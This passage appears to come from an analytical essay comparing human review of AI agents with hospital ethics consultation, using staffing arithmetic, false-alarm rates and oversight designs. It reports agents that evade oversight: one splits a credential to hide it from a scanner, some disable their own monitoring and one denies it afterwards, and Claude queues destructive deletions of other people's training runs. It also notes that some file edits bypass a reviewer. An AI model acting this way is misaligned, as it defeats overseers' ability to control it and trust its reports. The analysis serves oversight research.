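They also answer the worry about blame, but leave open who should pay compensation. Whoever sets the terms must explain and justify those terms if the agent causes harm that their role required them to guard against. This holds even if they did nothing wrong and couldn't have foreseen the particular event, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. Someone can owe an explanation without deserving blame, and the provider may owe one too.

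Baum and colleagues concede that written terms and regular inspections can also become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator but changes nothing. Anticipatory oversight must therefore pass the same removal test as any other review.

### A situation nobody anticipated

The hardest test is a case the terms don't cover. Suppose an applicant tells the recruitment agent in a screening chat that her partner is violent and reads her email. She hasn't told him she is looking for work in another city. The agent decides to invite her to an interview, and its instructions are to email invitations at once.

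The rules about career gaps and disabilities don't help her. A more general instruction to hand over any case that could endanger someone would help, but only if the agent recognises that this is one. Its task is to schedule interviews, and the danger comes from an ordinary email. Baum and colleagues themselves cite evidence that language models handle neatly presented moral problems well but have trouble picking out what matters morally from a lot of other information. Inspection at the end of the week could find the mistake, but the partner might have read the email days earlier.

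Some limits work even if nobody predicted the case. The company could hold every message for a few hours, which helps only if someone checks them. It could also give applicants a button that pauses their application and connects them to a person. The woman knows about the danger, so the agent wouldn't have to recognise it, but she would need to realise that the agent was about to email her.

Anticipatory oversight can therefore cover some unforeseen situations, mainly by making the agent wait or by letting the people affected start a review. When it fails, the head of recruitment still owes the applicant an explanation, because protecting confidential information was part of the job. That explanation may lead to better rules for later applicants, but it comes too late to stop the email from reaching her partner.

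## What the cases share and where they differ

Most of these forms of review can reach at least some decisions in time to change them, but there is much less evidence that they improve those decisions. The table compares eight forms, with Meta's Oversight Board representing company boards because it publishes the most figures. "No evidence" means there is no published figure or suitable test.

| Form of review | Trigger | Review time | Review window | Authority | Uptake | Demonstrated effect |
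|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ethics consultation | Usually a doctor or nurse | About a day | Often days; minutes in a cardiac arrest | Advice only | About 90% or more in the few hospitals that checked | Possibly shorter intensive-care stays, on very weak evidence |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A user's appeal or a question from Meta | 90 days; 2 to 30 if urgent | Meta has usually acted already | Binding on posts, advisory on policy | Nearly all rulings; 19% of recommendations demonstrably carried out | Restored posts; about 2.4 million users avoided a penalty |
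| OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | Automatic | Target of 30 minutes to alert staff and 30 to decide | Seconds for one action; about two and a half days before the Hugging Face breach | Staff can pause the activity | No evidence | Caught more bad actions in a small replay test |
| Waymo's remote assistance | A question from the car's software | Seconds | Seconds while moving; often longer once stopped | Advice only | No evidence | One known wrong answer; otherwise no evidence |
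| Permission prompts in Claude Code | Most edits, commands and network use | No evidence | Stays open until the user answers | Binding | Complete by design | Stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands |
| Automatic reviewer in Claude Code | Most actions except file reads and project edits | No evidence | Stays open until the verdict | Binding, though users can clear most blocks | Complete by design | Stopped 89% of the same commands |
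| Care robot's built-in rules | Any situation the rules cover | 76 milliseconds | No evidence | Overrides the robot's plan | 750 of 750 simulated situations | No evidence |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Left to companies | No limit set | Depends on the system | Overseer can override or stop the system | No evidence | No evidence; applies from December 2027 |

The uptake figures measure different things. Doctors can decline an ethicist's advice, but a coding agent can't run a command that the reviewer has blocked, so its uptake is 100% even when the block is a mistake.

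A reviewer's authority also has little to do with how good their judgement is. A coding agent has to follow a tired user's click, while an experienced ethicist can only advise a doctor. Waymo is an exception because it reserves its strongest power for specialists. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

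The clearest evidence of an effect comes from the test of coding agents, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous. But the test measures whether a reviewer recognises danger, which is easier than judging whether an action is right. The hospital trials dealt with real ethical disputes, but nobody could say which decisions were correct.

The review window is the least studied of these measures. Organisations often record how long a review took, but they rarely record when it would have come too late. Senator Markey's office found that driverless-car companies seem to decide for themselves how much signal delay is dangerous.

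The fastest reviews mostly answer the narrowest questions. The care robot's software needs milliseconds to check whether a patient has consented, and a remote helper needs seconds to see whether a bus has its lights on. An ethicist may need a day to find out what an unconscious woman would have wanted. But a slow review isn't necessarily a thorough one. When Meta reversed its decision as soon as the Oversight Board picked a case, much of the delay had come from waiting for someone to look at it.

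### How many people would human review need?

Suppose a company runs *S* agent sessions a day and refers a share *p* of them to people, who spend *h* hours of staff time on each. If everyone works eight hours, the number of people needed each day is

*S* × *p* × *h* / 8

Ten million sessions a day is a plausible round number for a large provider. The hospitals in the benchmarking data held about 3.5 consultations per 1,000 admissions. At that rate, the company would refer 35,000 sessions a day, so in two days it would hold more consultations than all US general hospitals do in a year. At an illustrative ten hours each, it would need

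10,000,000 × 0.0035 × 10 / 8 = 43,750 people

OpenAI's internal monitor passed only about one session in 20,000 to a person. At that rate, the company would hold 500 consultations a day and need 625 people.

Most hospital consultations take less than ten hours. The ethicists in Springfield averaged roughly three to five per consultation, so the table also gives numbers for four hours.

| Share of sessions referred | Consultations a day | People needed at 4 hours each | People needed at 10 hours each |
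|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 per 1,000, as in hospitals | 35,000 | 17,500 | 43,750 |
| 1 in 20,000, as at OpenAI | 500 | 250 | 625 |

Halving the hours spent on each referral reduces the staff needed by as much as halving the number of referrals. But the plausible range is much wider for referrals. Going from ten hours to four cuts the staff by 60%, while going from the hospital referral rate to OpenAI's cuts it by more than 98%. The number of staff needed for human review therefore depends almost entirely on what triggers a referral.

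These totals are too low for a real service. They count only the people at work on a given day, so a seven-day service whose staff work five days a week would employ 61,250 or 875 people before allowing for holidays. The totals also include no spare capacity for busy periods, and without it a queue can grow quickly, as Waymo's did during the power cut.

Neither referral rate is a good estimate of how many sessions deserve ethical review. A hospital admission can last for weeks and often involves decisions about life and death, while most agent sessions are routine. OpenAI's monitor looks mainly for broken rules, and any serious cases it misses are not referred to staff, which lowers its referral rate.

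### What a small false-alarm rate costs

The trigger also has to leave harmless actions alone. Claude Code's automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's March test. If a company checked ten million actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, the same rate would produce

10,000,000 × 0.004 = 40,000 needless alarms

Suppose 500 of those ten million actions were harmful, and the reviewer caught 83% of them, as it did with the real overreaching actions in the same test. It would catch 415, and only about one alarm in 100 would be real. A person who read these alarms all day would probably start to dismiss them, as users do with permission prompts.

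According to Anthropic, a false alarm in Claude Code usually makes the agent retry once and takes no human time. The same error rate would be unworkable if every alarm led to a ten-hour consultation, because the needless consultations alone would occupy 50,000 people. Even at six minutes each, they would occupy 500 people.

Alarms also add up over a session. According to Anthropic, about 10% of recent Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included at least one block. Some of those blocks were presumably correct. But if Gusto sent every session with a block to an ethicist, its referral rate would be nearly 30 times that of hospitals.

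A company can add more automatic checks between the first alarm and a person. To reduce about 40,000 alarms to 500 referrals, those checks would have to dismiss nearly 99% of the alarms while keeping the 415 that matter. This is hard, as the trade-off in Claude Code's second stage shows, and it also takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

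Reducing false alarms doesn't help with unchecked actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Claude Code's reviewer on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because some file edits bypass the reviewer.

### Five ways to fit review to the speed of the system

The simplest way to give a person time to think is to make the system wait. A coding agent can hold a command, and a taxi can stop. But waiting can delay other people, as it did patients and fire crews during the San Francisco power cut. It can also be expensive for the company. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it tightened security, and it says the wider security work came at great cost and delayed its research.

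Waiting also requires someone to come back and decide. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning, so an agent that stopped for approval at 1 a.m. would waste most of the night. If Claude Code has no user to ask and the reviewer keeps blocking it, the program ends the task.

Another way is to make actions reversible, so that people can review them later without delaying the work. Programmers do this by keeping earlier versions of their code. However, people have to notice a mistake while it can still be corrected, and they may review with less urgency because nothing seems to be waiting for them. Some effects also can't be undone, such as someone having read a medical record.

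Whether an action is reversible can depend on details that the command doesn't show. A command that is harmless when a programmer has saved all their work may destroy hours of it when they haven't. Claude Code's reviewer now receives information about unsaved work before judging commands that could discard it. It also checks whether code is going to a public or a private place.

A company could combine these two methods by making only irreversible actions wait. In Anthropic's data, 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, or 80,000 out of ten million. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 4,000 hours, or 500 working days. A large company could afford that, but each person would have to judge 160 actions a day. Anthropic's testers were missing nearly all the dangerous commands after 50 prompts, so the review probably wouldn't work well.

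Reviewing plans instead of steps reduces the number of decisions and lets people judge what the agent is trying to achieve, but they no longer see the details. During one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have wrecked other people's training runs. The automatic reviewer stopped it. A person who had approved a sensible plan hours earlier would have had no reason to expect these actions.

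Reviewing individual steps has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a problem spread across several steps. For example, OpenAI's long-running model hid a credential from a scanner by splitting it into two pieces. Catching this requires comparing the whole sequence with the plan, which a program can do more easily than a person who has to read days of activity.

People can also decide beforehand, as they do with do-not-resuscitate orders. They can deliberate for as long as they need, and the decision takes almost no time to apply. But they have to decide without the facts of the individual case. A rule fails if its writers didn't foresee the situation or if, as in the Cruise crash, the software can't recognise it.

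Finally, a company can automate the judgement itself. This keeps up with the agent and uses the facts of the case, which no other method does at this scale. But the automated reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent, and it usually can't ask the people affected what they want. The published tests mostly cover hacking, data leaks and destructive commands, not wider ethical questions.

Automation therefore seems most useful for sorting cases. An automatic reviewer can allow routine actions, block clearly forbidden ones, and hold uncertain, irreversible ones for a person to review. This depends on the reviewer identifying which cases are uncertain.

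### Differences that make AI agents easier to oversee

Hospital ethics consultation works under conditions that AI agents don't share. A patient's case usually lasts days, the ethicist can talk with the people involved, and the doctors and nurses share a professional duty to the patient. Some of these differences make agents easier to oversee.

A company can usually pause an agent without hurting it or anyone else, and pausing a coding agent mostly just delays its work. But patients go on deteriorating while people discuss their treatment, and keeping them alive may itself be the harm in dispute.

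Copies of an agent also let researchers test whether review helps. They can run the removal test by giving the same task to a thousand copies, only half of them with a reviewer, and comparing the results. This doesn't require denying help to a family in crisis. They can also plant a wrong action to see who catches it, which would be unacceptable with a real patient. OpenAI tested its new monitor by replaying earlier incidents, but it notes that an agent doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour, partly because its choices involve chance. It is therefore better to replay an incident many times than once.

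Agents also leave detailed logs. A reviewer can read every command an agent ran, while a hospital ethicist who wants to know how a decision came about has to rely on notes and people's memories. Logs make it quick to check a random sample of sessions that raised no alarm. Hospitals could sample patients' records too, but this would take longer and miss conversations that nobody wrote down.

A developer who finds a common mistake can also correct it for all the model's users at once, by changing the instructions or retraining the model, as long as the change doesn't cause new mistakes. When an ethicist shows one team how to handle a difficult family, by contrast, staff elsewhere may never hear of it.

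### Differences that make oversight harder

Copying a model also spreads its errors, so thousands of copies can make the same mistake on the same day. Two doctors may make different mistakes, which gives a colleague some chance of noticing.

Agents can also hand work to other agents, which makes it harder to tell what a person authorised. The delegating agent's instructions reach the helper in the same form as a user's request, so the task looks fully approved. Claude Code checks the task when one agent delegates it and checks the helper's actions before the result goes back. Anthropic includes the first check because, once the helper starts work, the helper's reviewer may be unable to tell that the user never asked for the task. By contrast, a nurse who doubts an order can ask the doctor whether the patient agreed to it.

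The logs are less reliable if agents can interfere with the systems that monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. Hospital staff can also hide things from an ethicist, but an ethicist can usually hear from several people with different interests, while a monitor often relies on records produced by the agent it is checking.

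The cases also differ in professional duty. Doctors and nurses can lose their licences, and colleagues may report them. Clinical ethicists come from medicine, nursing, social work, chaplaincy, law and philosophy, according to *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, so they may notice different problems. Agents sometimes show restraint, as a few did before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody yet has good grounds to rely on that restraint as a hospital relies on a conscientious nurse.

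Waymo requires its remote helpers to hold driving licences and checks their driving history, criminal records and colour vision. These checks are useful for someone who has to interpret a road scene, but they don't show how the helper would weigh a passenger's convenience against an ambulance's need to get through. Hospitals have developed norms for many of their hardest choices over decades of disputes, while companies that run agents are still working out equivalent ones.

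The people affected by an agent's actions are also harder to hear from than patients are. An ethicist can often find a relative, a guardian or a nurse who knows the patient. When an agent collects the names of people treated for depression, none of them is present and no one in the session speaks for them. This difference is easy to exaggerate, though, because 84% of the patients in Mahadevan and colleagues' study couldn't make their own decisions, and patients and families rarely start a consultation.

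This changes which problems get noticed. Hospital consultations often start with an open conflict, but an agent and its user usually work toward the same result, even when it will harm someone else. The people the landlord's program marks down would object, but they don't know it exists.

Companies could partly restore the missing trigger by telling people when an agent has made an important decision about them and letting them pause it before it takes effect. This would suit recruitment and housing, where the company already has applicants' contact details. It would do little for a maintainer when a stranger's agent is about to attack their software, because the agent's operator may not know who will be affected until afterward.
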